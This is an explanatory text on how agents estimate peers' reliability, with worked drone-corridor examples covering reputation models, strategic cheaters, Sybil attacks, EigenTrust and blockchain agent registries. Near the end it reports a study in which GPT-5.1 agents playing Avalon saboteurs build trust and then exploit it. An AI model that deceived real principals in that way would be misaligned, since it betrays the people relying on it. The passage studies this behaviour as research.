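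A mixed record also makes comparisons between peers unfair. Another agent might have been right about all four of its corridors over open ground and 11 of its 16 between buildings. Its overall hit rate would be 75%, compared with B's 90%, even though it did as well as B over open ground and better between buildings. A peer that can choose its tasks can raise its hit rate by leaving the hard ones to others.

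A could keep a separate record for each type of task, which would give it something like Marsh's situational trust. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir call this property granularity. Only ten of the 25 models they compare make trust depend on the context. They treat the others as a special case in which the context is always the same, as it roughly is on a trading website. Liu describes a similar idea, in which a list of trust values for different aspects of an agent's behaviour replaces a single number.

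The estimate of 0.50 for B between buildings is based on only four cases, though, and the split could be an accident. If B were equally reliable everywhere, the chance that both mistakes would fall among those four corridors is 6/190, or about 3%. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because A may also have tried dividing the cases by weather, time of day, or height. If A tried ten unrelated divisions, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 27%. A should therefore prefer divisions it has a reason to make, as it does here if it knows that buildings block B's sensors.

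A can also use B's record on one type of task when estimating its reliability on another, but give that record less weight. If A counts each open corridor as a quarter of a case, the 16 successes over open ground add four successes to the record between buildings. The estimate there becomes (1 + 4 + 2) / 10 = 0.70. A weight of zero would give 0.50, and full weight would give 0.86 again. Any weight above three eighths would put B's estimate above A's general 75%. To set the weight, A needs to compare how agents with long records on both types of task perform on each.

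A must divide its own record in the same way. If A also does worse on tall buildings and is right only 60% of the time there, B is still the better source at 70%.

### Reliable until it matters

The methods so far assume that B's reliability may change but does not respond to what A believes. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the agents in their model do not adapt to rewards or punishments. But dishonest agents do adapt. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, though the buyer became suspicious just in time. Two of the men had good ratings, partly because they had rated each other favourably and partly because they had made honest sales beforehand.

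If a reputation system gives every review the same weight, a seller can earn a good reputation on small sales and use it to cheat on a large one. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) calls this weakness value imbalance.

Whether this pays depends on what the cheat stands to lose. Suppose B's company earns a fee of 2 for each report, and after each report there is a 95% chance that A will ask for another. The company can then expect 19 more reports, worth 38. If A stops asking as soon as it discovers a lie, lying pays when

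gain from the lie > probability of discovery × value of future business

On an ordinary day, B's company gains 10 from having the corridor to itself. If A is certain to discover the lie, lying would gain the company 10 but lose it 38, so B reports honestly. On the day of a large delivery, an empty corridor is worth 60, so B lies, even though its record from ordinary days looks just like an honest agent's.

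If A discovers only one lie in five, the expected loss is 7.6 and lying is worthwhile on ordinary days too. If B's company is about to leave the market, it has no future business to lose, so any gain makes lying worthwhile. Kerr and Cohen consider this exit problem extremely difficult and find that it affects most of the systems they examined. They also describe reputation lag, the time between a fraud and its discovery. In their simulated market, a buyer takes 14 days to learn that a seller has cheated, and the seller can cheat many others in the meantime.

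Breaking off contact after one lie is also harsher than most of the formulas. Suppose A follows B while its estimate for B is above 0.75, and A discovers and counts every lie. If B has been right in 180 of 200 cases and A forgets nothing, B can tell 39 lies in a row before the estimate falls below 0.75. Forgetting makes A quicker to react to lies and also quicker to forgive them. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, B can tell only two lies after a long run of correct reports, and a third brings the estimate down to 0.69. Three accurate reports then bring it back above 0.75.

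An agent can exploit this by alternating between good and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues simulated a provider that was good for two steps and bad for the next two, and every method they tried had an average error close to 0.5 on it. They considered this pattern unrealistic because the provider would gain little. That is true if the stakes are always the same, but a provider that can time its bad periods to coincide with large orders may gain a lot. Their method does report low certainty for such a provider, which a cautious agent can take as a reason to stay away. A could also forget failures more slowly than successes, but an honest peer that makes occasional mistakes would then look worse than it is.

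Kerr and Cohen tested such tactics in a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers, a third of whom followed the cheating strategy under study. They made every buyer report honestly to give the reputation systems their best chance. The strategic sellers still cheated successfully, without needing to know which reputation system the market used. Designers had often tested their systems only against sellers that cheated at random. Hazard and Singh (2009) propose a stricter standard and measure how a reputation system responds to an agent trying to maximise its own gain.

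Giving large transactions more weight, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, does not prevent the first large fraud. Before it happens, the record contains only small honest sales, so the estimate is as high as it would be with equal weights. The weighting matters only afterwards, when it makes the fraud lower the estimate more. A separate record for large stakes works better, because a peer that has never handled a large job then starts close to the prior. *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model* similarly points out that most switching models use only the outcomes of past interactions, although the context can reveal a lot about when an agent is likely to change its behaviour.

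Kerr and Cohen's own remedy, Basic Trunits, limits the total value of sales a seller can have open at once. Each seller has a balance of trust units and must set some aside for every sale, in proportion to its value. The seller gets them back with a bonus if the sale is honest and loses them if it is not. Since the same units cannot secure two sales at once, a seller cannot cheat an unlimited number of buyers before the first one complains. However, an honest newcomer must wait before it can make large sales, and the market needs an operator that can block transactions. A seller with steady sales can also accumulate more units than its business needs and cheat with the surplus, and a seller that is leaving the market can cheat because it no longer needs its units. Giving newcomers a free starting balance would encourage cheats to come back under new names.

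### Agreement is not accuracy

All of these methods require A to find out whether B was right, and A's own decisions can prevent this. If A keeps its drones away whenever B reports a blocked corridor, it never learns which of those corridors were clear. The record then misses B's false alarms but includes the times B wrongly reported a corridor clear and drones were damaged.

When outcomes are missing, A may be tempted to count a success each time B gives the same answer as A. This measures how similar B is to A. Consider 100 corridors, of which A gets 75 right and 25 wrong. Ten of A's mistakes come from a public map that leaves out some new buildings, and B uses the same map. Here is how B and three other possible peers would score:

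| Peer | Right | Agrees with A |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of A | 75 | 100 |
| B, wrong only where the map misled both | 90 | 85 |
| A peer that is wrong in ten cases where A is right | 90 | 65 |
| A peer that is never wrong | 100 | 75 |

The copy, which can teach A nothing, gets the best score. The perfect peer scores lower than B because A counts each of the peer's corrections as a mistake. More cases would only make A more certain of the wrong ranking. Researchers sometimes build such histories into their tests. For example, the histories in KAIROS, a benchmark of how language models respond to their peers, record agreement.

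A can estimate B's reliability from how often they agree if A knows its own reliability and the two agents' errors are independent. If A is right 75% of the time and B's reliability is b, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is 0.75b + 0.25(1 − b). An agreement rate of 70% would mean that b is 0.90. But B actually agrees with A 85% of the time, which would make b 1.2, an impossible value. A result above 1 is a warning that the errors are not independent, but a weaker dependence would produce a wrong estimate that still looked plausible.

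### Estimating reliability from disagreement

With three or more judges, A does not even need to know its own reliability. Suppose another agent, C, also reports on the corridors, that all three agents make independent errors, and that each is equally reliable for clear and blocked corridors. Write each agent's edge as twice its reliability minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two agents, twice their agreement rate minus 1 is then equal to the product of their edges. If A and B agree in 70% of cases, A and C in 65%, and B and C in 74%, the three products are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.48. B's edge squared is

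0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64

so its edge is 0.8 and its reliability is 90%. The same calculation gives 75% for A and 80% for C. Nobody has looked at a single corridor.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method. Their example had five anaesthetists who graded patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic, with no record of the correct grades. The method allows more than two answers and estimates a separate error rate for each type of mistake, so it can represent a judge that often raises false alarms but rarely misses an obstacle. For the corridors, it works like this:

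1. Give each corridor a provisional probability of being blocked, such as the share of agents that reported it as blocked.
2. Use these probabilities as if they were fractions of verified cases. A corridor at two thirds counts as two thirds of a blocked corridor and one third of a clear one. From these counts, estimate how common blocked corridors are and how often each agent gives each answer for each type.
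3. Recalculate the probability for every corridor, using the new error rates to decide how much each agent's answer counts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If only B reports a corridor as blocked, the provisional probability that it is blocked is one third. Suppose step 2 estimates the agents' reliabilities at 75%, 90% and 80%, and blocked corridors are as common as clear ones. Step 3 then compares 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.045 for "blocked" with 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.06 for "clear". The probability rises to 43% because B is estimated to be more reliable than either of the two agents that disagreed with it.

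Each round of the procedure makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one. Three good judges can also show the same pattern of disagreements as three who nearly always report the opposite of the truth, so the method has to start by assuming that the judges are mostly right.

Its most serious weakness is the assumption that, once the true state of a corridor is fixed, one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely. Suppose A and B share a faulty map and therefore agree in 80% of cases instead of 70%, while C's errors remain independent. The three-agent calculation now gives these results:

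| Agent | Actual reliability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 81% |
| B | 90% | 99% |
| C | 80% | 74% |

C, the only agent that does not use the map, drops from second place to last. The calculation counts the extra agreement between A and B as evidence that both are accurate, so C appears to be wrong whenever it contradicts their shared mistake. Dawid and Skene's procedure has the same problem and can make it worse with each round, because the agents that agree gain weight and pull the estimated truth towards their answers. Adding agents that use the same map would strengthen the false majority.

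One remedy is to choose judges with different data and methods, which usually costs more than running several copies of the same system. Another is to verify a sample of outcomes, including cases where everyone agrees. Agents tend to investigate only their disagreements, so they miss the mistakes they all share. Among the 100 corridors above, A and B agree on 85 and are both wrong on ten of these. If A sends a scout drone to 20 of the 85, chosen at random, it has about a 94% chance of finding at least one shared mistake.

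## What are reports from third parties worth?

A has verified 20 of B's reports, so it hardly needs anyone else's opinion of B. Most peers will have a shorter record. Suppose a new agent, D, starts reporting on corridors, and A has checked three of its reports and found them all correct. Like the provider with three successes in Teacy's example, D gets an estimate of 0.80 with a confidence of only 87%. Collecting more cases takes time and exposes A's drones to D's mistakes. Other companies may have already checked reports from D, so A can ask them to act as witnesses.

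Teacy, Patel and colleagues start from this situation in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* and warn that witnesses may give false accounts when it benefits them.

### How a report can mislead

A witness may want to make D look bad because it competes with D, or good because it is D's partner. It can misstate how often D was right, but Teacy thinks it may do the most damage by exaggerating how many cases it has seen. For example, an estimate of 0.66 from about 800 cases drops to 0.61 if a witness adds 400 cases, half of them failures. If the witness claims 10,000 cases with the same split, the estimate drops to 0.51.

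Honest witnesses can mislead too. One company may count a report as correct if it arrives within the hour, while A needs it within a minute. D may also serve some clients better than others. Teacy gives the example of a video service that reaches two customers over different networks. A poor picture for one customer is weak evidence of what the other will see, but if the service's own computers keep failing, both will notice. So a witness in different circumstances can still provide some information.

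A third problem is counting the same experience twice. Suppose company E has had five dealings with D and reports them to a trade association, which pools its members' records. If A asks both E and the association, it will count the five dealings as ten. Teacy proposes that "reputation brokers" run such pools in large systems, and warns against using a witness together with a broker that the witness reports to. Asking only the broker takes fewer messages, but A can then judge only the pool as a whole, so a single liar among the members is hard to find. Witnesses should also report only their own dealings, because otherwise A may get its own cases back and mistake them for new evidence.

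### Discounting a doubtful witness

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, present a trust model that allows for inaccurate reports. In Teacy's detailed account of it, A would proceed as follows:

1. Estimate D's reliability from A's own cases. If the confidence in this estimate reaches a threshold, stop. With Teacy's threshold of 95% and margin of 0.2, B passes, so A asks nobody about B, but D fails.
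2. Ask each witness for two numbers, its successes and its failures with D. Under the beta model, no other detail of the witness's experience would change the estimate. (The totals do not include dates, however, so A cannot give old cases less weight.)
3. Estimate each witness's accuracy from what happened after its similar reports in the past.
4. Shrink each report according to that accuracy.
5. Add the remaining counts to A's own.

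These figures are Teacy's, but the example is about corridors instead of web services. Witness E says D was right four times and wrong once, which gives a mean of 0.71. Witness F says D was right 15 times and wrong 46 times, which gives 0.25.

For step 3, A sorts past reports by their means into five ranges (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on). A has dealt 32 times with peers that E had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and 22 of those dealings went well. This gives Beta(23, 11), and 78% of that distribution lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so E's accuracy is 0.78. A has also dealt 15 times with peers that F had rated between 0.2 and 0.4. Three to six good dealings would have fitted F's reports, but 11 went well. Only 0.5% of the resulting distribution lies in F's range, so F's accuracy is 0.005.

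In step 4, A moves the mean and the standard deviation of each report towards those of a flat distribution, 0.5 and 0.289. The accuracy is the share of the original distance that remains. E's mean becomes 0.5 + 0.78 × (0.714 − 0.5) = 0.667, and its standard deviation rises from 0.160 to 0.188. The beta distribution with these two values is about Beta(3.52, 1.76), and subtracting the flat prior's 1 from each parameter leaves the counts for step 5:

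| Source | Right and wrong, as reported | Accuracy | Right and wrong, as counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own cases | 3 and 0 | – | 3 and 0 |
| E | 4 and 1 | 0.78 | 2.52 and 0.76 |
| F | 15 and 46 | 0.005 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Total | 22 and 47 | | 5.53 and 0.77 |

If A took both reports at face value, it would estimate D's reliability at 23/71, or 0.32. With the reports discounted, the estimate is 6.53/8.30, or 0.79. F's 61 claimed cases then have almost no effect, but E's honest report doesn't help much either. A's confidence rises from 87% to about 90%. That is still below the threshold, so A needs more witnesses or more cases of its own.

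Shrinking the standard deviation as well as the mean protects A against exaggerated numbers. If A had no experience of F's reports, F's accuracy would be 0.2, because a flat distribution puts a fifth of its weight in each of the five ranges. F's 61 cases would then count as about 1.2.

The method ignores a bad witness's reports, though it could sometimes correct for their errors. Peers that F criticised usually served A well, so A could treat F's criticism as mild praise, at least until F noticed and changed its reports. And if A avoids everyone F criticises, it will never discover that the criticism was false, just as it never discovers that B's alarms were false when it avoids the corridors B warns about.

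Teacy tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 witnesses and 101 service providers, whose reliabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The customers had never dealt with the providers themselves. Lying witnesses reversed their estimates, so 0.9 became 0.1, and noisy ones added random errors. Teacy compared TRAVOS with a version of the Beta Reputation System that discards opinions far from the average because it assumes most witnesses are accurate.

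In the runs with liars, TRAVOS's average error was never higher than its rival's, and it fell as customers gained experience with the witnesses. The rival did not learn, so its error stayed constant. If every witness lied, both did worse than a customer that assumed a reliability of 0.5 for every provider. The rival did slightly better than TRAVOS when all witnesses were noisy and the customer had dealt with each fewer than ten times. In another test, where half the witnesses lied, adding reports to a customer's own evidence made its estimates temporarily worse when it had ten past dealings with each witness, but not when it had 20.

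These liars always lied in the same way, which made them easy to detect. A witness could instead report honestly on 30 unimportant peers and then lie about the one it cares about. Dishonest sellers use the same tactic when they build up a good record before committing a large fraud.

### Roles, references and social ties

TRAVOS can judge a witness only after A has tested some of its reports. ReGreT, an earlier model, also uses relationships between agents. Nunes and colleagues describe its individual dimension, which covers direct experience, and its social dimension, which covers other agents' experiences and the structure of the society. A third, "ontological" dimension combines different aspects of a reputation, such as delivery, price and quality. Knowing how agents are related is useful before A has any record of a witness's reports. If F's company competes with D's, A has reason to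 doubt F's criticism of D even if it is F's first report. But a competitor's criticism can also be right, and A may not know who owns each company.

FIRE extends ReGreT. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, combines four sources, so that an agent can form an estimate even when some of them are missing:

- Direct experience: A's own ratings of D.
- Witnesses: ratings from agents that A knows. An acquaintance with no experience of D passes the question on to its own acquaintances.
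- Roles: rules about what to expect from a relationship, for example that agents in the same company usually serve one another well.
- Certified references: ratings that D collected from earlier clients and presents itself.

Ratings run from −1 to +1, and recent ones count for more. FIRE takes a weighted average within each source and then another across the sources. Each source's weight is its general importance multiplied by the reliability of its current value. For example, suppose all sources are equally important and no role rule applies. D has a value of 1.0 from A's own cases (reliability 0.3), 0.4 from witnesses (reliability 0.6) and 1.0 from references (reliability 0.2). D's overall value is then (0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0) / 1.1, or about 0.67.

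References save A from searching for witnesses, but D chooses which references to show. An agent that failed in half of its 40 jobs can still present 20 good references. So even if the references are genuine, A can learn little from them about how often D fails unless it also knows how many jobs D has done.

Huynh tested FIRE in a simulated market against SPORAS, an older reputation service, and against customers without a trust model. In some runs the market stayed the same, while in others agents joined, left, moved or changed their performance. In further runs, Huynh varied how often witnesses and referees lied. Huynh concludes that FIRE can provide an estimate in most circumstances and that its model of reporters' credibility deals effectively with inaccurate reports. Huynh also lets agents adjust FIRE's settings as conditions change. Since Teacy and Huynh tested their models against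 different alternatives and in different simulated markets, their results do not show whether TRAVOS or FIRE is better.

### One score for a whole network

In TRAVOS and FIRE, each agent forms its own view of D. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give every member of a network a single score that is the same for everyone. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were spreading fake files. Each member subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other member, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the total so that its trust adds up to 1. Three agents might end up with these values:

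| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's opinion | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B's opinion | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C's opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three start with a score of 1/3. B's new score is the sum of the opinions about B, each multiplied by the score of the agent that holds it: 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.43. C gets 0.23 and A stays at 0.33. The next round uses the new scores as weights, so C's opinion counts for less and B drops to 0.38. After more rounds, the scores settle at 0.33 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.27 for C.

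These scores are shares of the network's trust. B's 0.40 does not mean that B is right 40% of the time, so A can't use it to calculate an expected loss. The division also hides how much evidence there was, since eight good downloads from B and two from C give the same row as 80 and 20.

A group whose members vouch only for one another can end up with almost all the trust in the calculation. Let C now stand for such a group, and suppose that A and B each put 0.9 of their trust in each other and, by mistake, 0.1 in C. In every round, C keeps all the trust it has and gains a tenth of what A and B hold, until its share is practically 100%.

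Kamvar and colleagues counter this with pre-trusted peers, members the network has independent reason to trust, such as its founders. A fixed share of all trust returns to them in each round. If A is pre-trusted, the ring ends up with 29% of the trust when that share is 20%, and 9% when it is 50%. The protection depends on choosing these peers well, and the larger their share, the more the score reflects their opinions alone.

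Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust works very well against three kinds of malicious coalition but poorly against two cooperating groups. In such an attack, one group can earn real trust by providing good files, then vouch for the other, which distributes bad files.

### Fake identities and fresh starts

Where new accounts are easy to create, one operator can run hundreds of fake witnesses, which security researchers call Sybils. TRAVOS limits the influence of each untested witness, but not their combined influence. Twenty new accounts that each claim 100 successes with a crony can raise A's estimate of the crony from 0.50 to 0.72. In EigenTrust, a ring's total trust doesn't depend on how many accounts it has. The ring in the example gets 29% whether it has three members or three thousand, because trust enters it only through A's and B's mistakes.

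An agent can also escape a bad record by opening a new account, unless newcomers start with too low a score for this to help. SPORAS starts them at the bottom of the scale, and nobody can fall below that level. EigenTrust has a similar effect because it gives both strangers and proven cheats a score of zero. Honest newcomers then look the same as returning cheats, and they may have to accept low pay or small jobs until someone trusts them.

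An entry fee also deters cheats, but it may need to be very high. B's company could gain 60 by lying on the day of a large delivery. If it can start again under a new name after being caught, only a fee above 60 makes the lie unprofitable. An honest company that earns 2 per report and expects to sell 20 reports would earn 40, so the same fee would keep it out. A refundable deposit is fairer, though the newcomer must find the money and somebody must decide who has cheated. A registry can also tie each account to a verified company, which makes a fresh start harder but excludes operators that cannot or will not prove who they are.

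### Reputations in repeated games of Avalon

Language-model agents can form reputations without a formula. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games of Avalon between agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the five-player version, two players are secretly saboteurs. Leaders propose teams for missions, everyone votes on each team, and one saboteur on a team can make its mission fail. In most games, agents kept notes on one another from earlier games.

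Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" in these notes across a series of 50 games with the same five players. After game 20, the two players with the most favourable words got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 for the two with the fewest. Without the places that leaders gave themselves, the difference was 38%. This compares only four players in one series, so it is weak evidence about how strongly reputation affects choices in general.

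The agents' use of reputation was also questionable. The program drew the roles at random for each game, so a player's loyalty in earlier games was no evidence of its loyalty in the next. Agents could learn only about habits from earlier games, such as how a player talks when it is a saboteur. Some agents noticed the problem, and one warned in game 35 that relying on past games could be a trap. Since all five had played the same games and learned every role afterwards, an agent that cited a past game was often repeating evidence that the others already had.

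Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, with five to ten players. The saboteurs won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. Memory may have helped the loyal players, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. Agents with more time to reason were better at exploiting trust. Saboteurs let early missions succeed in nine of 12 games at the two higher reasoning settings, compared with 27 of 76 five-player games at the lowest setting, though 12 games is again a small sample.

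### Registries for AI agents

Avalon's players had fixed names and a shared history, but ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registries, is meant for AI agents that have never met. It has one registry for identities, one for client feedback, and one for independent checks of an agent's work. The identity and feedback registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 feedback records from 197 client addresses.

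Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. By then they had more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a working service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
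| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose first funds came, directly or through other accounts, from the same source. This is circumstantial evidence, since one platform may pay the set-up costs of unrelated users. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

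The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of the selected feedback, and clients can enter almost any number. Some entered ratings out of five or out of 100, while others entered revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent had an average of 99.9 from 1,552 records, and a single entry of about −155,000 would have reduced it to zero. Even with a maximum of 100 per entry, one perfect rating was enough to raise a typical agent to 90. On Base, such an entry cost a median of $0.0027, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new account. The study did not test whether anyone lost money as a result.

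The standard's specification warns against averaging everyone's feedback and leaves it to clients or outside services to choose credible reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the systems needed to rate reviewers do not exist yet. They also found no working registry for independent checks on any of the three blockchains.

They recommend fixed scales, a median or trimmed average, proof of a transaction with every record, and a limit on the influence of accounts funded from the same source. They did not build or test these changes. A median resists a few extreme entries, but it would not currently help on Base, where flagged reviewers supplied more than 90% of the feedback. Proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but two colluding agents could pay each other and lose only the transaction fees.

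*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, software version, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. This would help A notice when a company replaces the model behind a familiar name. It would also help with a weakness particular to ERC-8004, where feedback is attached to an identity token that the owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record without having earned it.

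*AgentValve* (2026) proposes to limit the damage false reputations can do, even if nobody detects them. Honest agents set how much they are willing to risk on others, and fake accounts cannot raise the total that honest agents have extended to the fakes' part of the network. If that total is 50, a thousand fakes have to share it. An honest newcomer also has nothing to draw on until an established agent is willing to risk something on it.

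## When two analyses disagree, how much weight should each get?

A's analysis indicates that the corridor is clear, but B reports that it is blocked. A is right 75% of the time, and it estimates that B is right 19/22 of the time, or about 86%. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. In 88 typical cases, both would be right in 57, both wrong in three, only B right in 19, and only A right in nine. Since they disagree about the corridor, only the last 28 cases are relevant. B is right in 19 of them, so the probability that the corridor is blocked is 19/28, or about 68%.

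This is lower than the 86% A would get by adopting B's judgement, because A's own analysis is evidence on the other side. The difference can change what A should do. Suppose A would lose 50 by flying a drone into a blocked corridor, and a tight deadline raises the loss from a detour to 40. At 86%, launching has an expected loss of 43, so A should take the detour. At 68%, the expected loss is 34, so A should launch even though it thinks the corridor is probably blocked.

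### Weighing sources by their odds

A can get the same 68% from odds. An agent's odds of being right are its reliability divided by its probability of being wrong, which gives 0.75/0.25 = 3 for A and 19/3, or about 6.33, for B. When the two disagree, the odds that B is right are 6.33/3, or about 2.1 to 1. With more agents, A multiplies the odds of everyone who reports "blocked", does the same for "clear", and compares the two products. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each agent gets a weight:

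weight = log(reliability / (1 − reliability))

| Reliability | Odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% (A) | 3 | 1.10 |
| 86% (B) | 6.33 | 1.85 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

An agent that guesses gets zero weight, and one that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so A should count its report in favour of the opposite answer. Weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, so it takes 12 agents that are right 60% of the time to outweigh one that is right 99% of the time.

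*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studies groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to find the right course of action. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the members' errors are independent, the group is most likely to be right when it weights each vote by the logarithm of that member's odds of being right and picks the side with the larger total. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. One of the best members alone would be right in 90% of cases, a simple majority in 87.7%, and the weighted vote in 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two best members when they agree and otherwise follows the majority of the other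 three.

Weak members do not always help. In a group with reliabilities of 55%, 60% and 70%, the third member outweighs the other two together, so the group should follow that member alone. If the first member improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule, though it is right only 72% of the time, compared with 70% for the best member alone. An agent's weight depends only on its own reliability, so A can calculate it once and use it in any group, but how much that agent influences the decision also depends on who else is in the group.

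The calculation needs adjusting when its assumptions do not hold. If 80% of corridors are clear, A should start from odds of 4 to 1 for "clear", and the probability that today's corridor is blocked drops from 68% to 35%. B may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If B recognises 95% of blocked corridors but raises a false alarm for 20% of clear ones, its report of "blocked" has odds of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, while a report of "clear" would have odds of 0.80/0.05 = 16. If both answers were equally likely, B would be right 87.5% of the time, close to the 86% in the example, but today's report would raise the probability of "blocked" to only 61%. The theorem also assumes that everyone wants the group to get the right answer, which B's company may not want on a day when it would profit from an empty corridor.

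### Why B's average reliability is enough for one decision

Only the mean of A's estimate for B, Beta(19, 3), matters today, as in Teacy's single interactions. If B's reliability is p, the probability that only B is right is 0.25 × p, and the probability that only A is right is 0.75 × (1 − p). Both are linear in p, so averaging them over A's distribution for p gives the same result as using its mean. Beta(190, 30), which has the same mean but ten times as much evidence, would also give 68%.

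However, A must calculate the odds from the mean of p, not average the odds. The average of p / (1 − p) under Beta(19, 3) is 9.5, which would put the probability of a blocked corridor too high, at 76%. Averaging the odds ignores the evidence that the disagreement provides about B. A disagrees more often with an unreliable agent than with a reliable one, so today's disagreement makes lower values of p a little more likely.

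The spread matters if A can gather more evidence before it decides. Four more mistakes in a row would bring B's odds below A's if the estimate is Beta(19, 3), but it would take 34 if the estimate is Beta(190, 30). Checking more of B's record is therefore much more likely to change A's mind in the first case.

### Counting heads

Suppose two more agents, G and H, also report that the corridor is clear. Each is right 60% of the time, so its odds of being right are 1.5. If their errors are independent, the combined odds for "clear" are 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75, slightly more than B's 6.33, and the probability that the corridor is clear rises from 32% to 52%.

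If G and H both copied a single source that is right 60% of the time, A should count that source only once. The odds for "clear" are then 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and the probability that the corridor is blocked is 58%. If they copied A, they add nothing, and that probability stays at 68%. A simple vote would favor "clear" three to one in every case.

Even occasional reliance on a shared source can reverse the result. Suppose G and H use the same source in a fraction c of cases and work independently in the rest, and A can't tell which happened today. The probability that both are right is 0.36 + 0.24c, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.16 + 0.24c. Together with A, they outweigh B only if the first probability is more than 2.11 times the second. If c is greater than 1/12, it isn't, and A should still consider the corridor more likely blocked than clear.

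*Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports a formula for the number of independent experts that would be as useful as J experts whose errors have a correlation of r:

equivalent number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. The formula is for experts who estimate a quantity, so A can't apply it directly to votes, but correlation also reduces the value of extra votes.

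Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs, so that errors may be related within a bloc but are independent between blocs. A would find the best way to combine the answers in each bloc, estimate how often the combined answer is right, and give the whole bloc one log-odds weight. They expect this to work well even if small correlations remain between blocs. The blocs can affect accuracy even when every voter is equally reliable. In one of their examples, nine voters form three blocs of three. In each bloc, one unknown member is certain to be wrong and the other two are each right 90% of the time, so each voter has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority in each bloc and then a majority of the blocs raises this to 90.5%.

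Agreement can even be a bad sign in this example. At least one member of each group is always wrong, so when all three agree, they are all wrong. Reversing the answer of every unanimous group raises the success rate to 91.4%. This pattern is unusual, but it shows that A needs to know how its sources' errors are related, as well as how often each source is right. A can use records of verified outcomes to check how often G and H were wrong together.

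### May A trust a convincing analysis?

So far, A has weighted its own answer by its usual accuracy of 75%. But A has just examined the evidence about this corridor, and its analysis looks convincing. Philosophers have debated whether this is a reason to discount the other side, mostly for "epistemic peers", meaning two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. "Equals" is clearer here, because B is A's peer only in the sense that B has no authority over A.

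In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, under which people should give an equal's conclusion the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish and name different winners. On this view, each should be 50% confident in their own answer. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident in every such dispute, that friend would expect to have been right in 14 of 20 disputes, and would conclude that they are the better judge without checking any results. Elga considers this absurd, because comparing two sets of answers with each other can't show which set is more accurate.

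Despite its name, the view also applies to people who are not equals. In Elga's general version, you should give yourself the same probability of being right as you would have given before thinking the question through, assuming that a disagreement arose in these circumstances. For A, this is 9/28, or 32%, which matches the answer from the odds. Circumstances can change the figure. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather, a disagreement on a hot day may leave you 80% confident that the friend is wrong. Similarly, A could give B's report less weight in fog if B has a poor record in fog.

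Elga also points out that the view does not generally require averaging the two probabilities. Averaging A's 25% for "blocked" with the 86% from B's report would give 56% instead of 68%. The error would be larger if both agents reported "blocked". Their independent reports would have combined odds of 3 × 6.33 = 19, or a probability of 95%, but the average would be only 81%. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, makes a similar point about people who share their evidence. If you are 92% confident and learn that an equal is 91% confident, you should usually become more confident, because their answer makes it less likely that you made a mistake.

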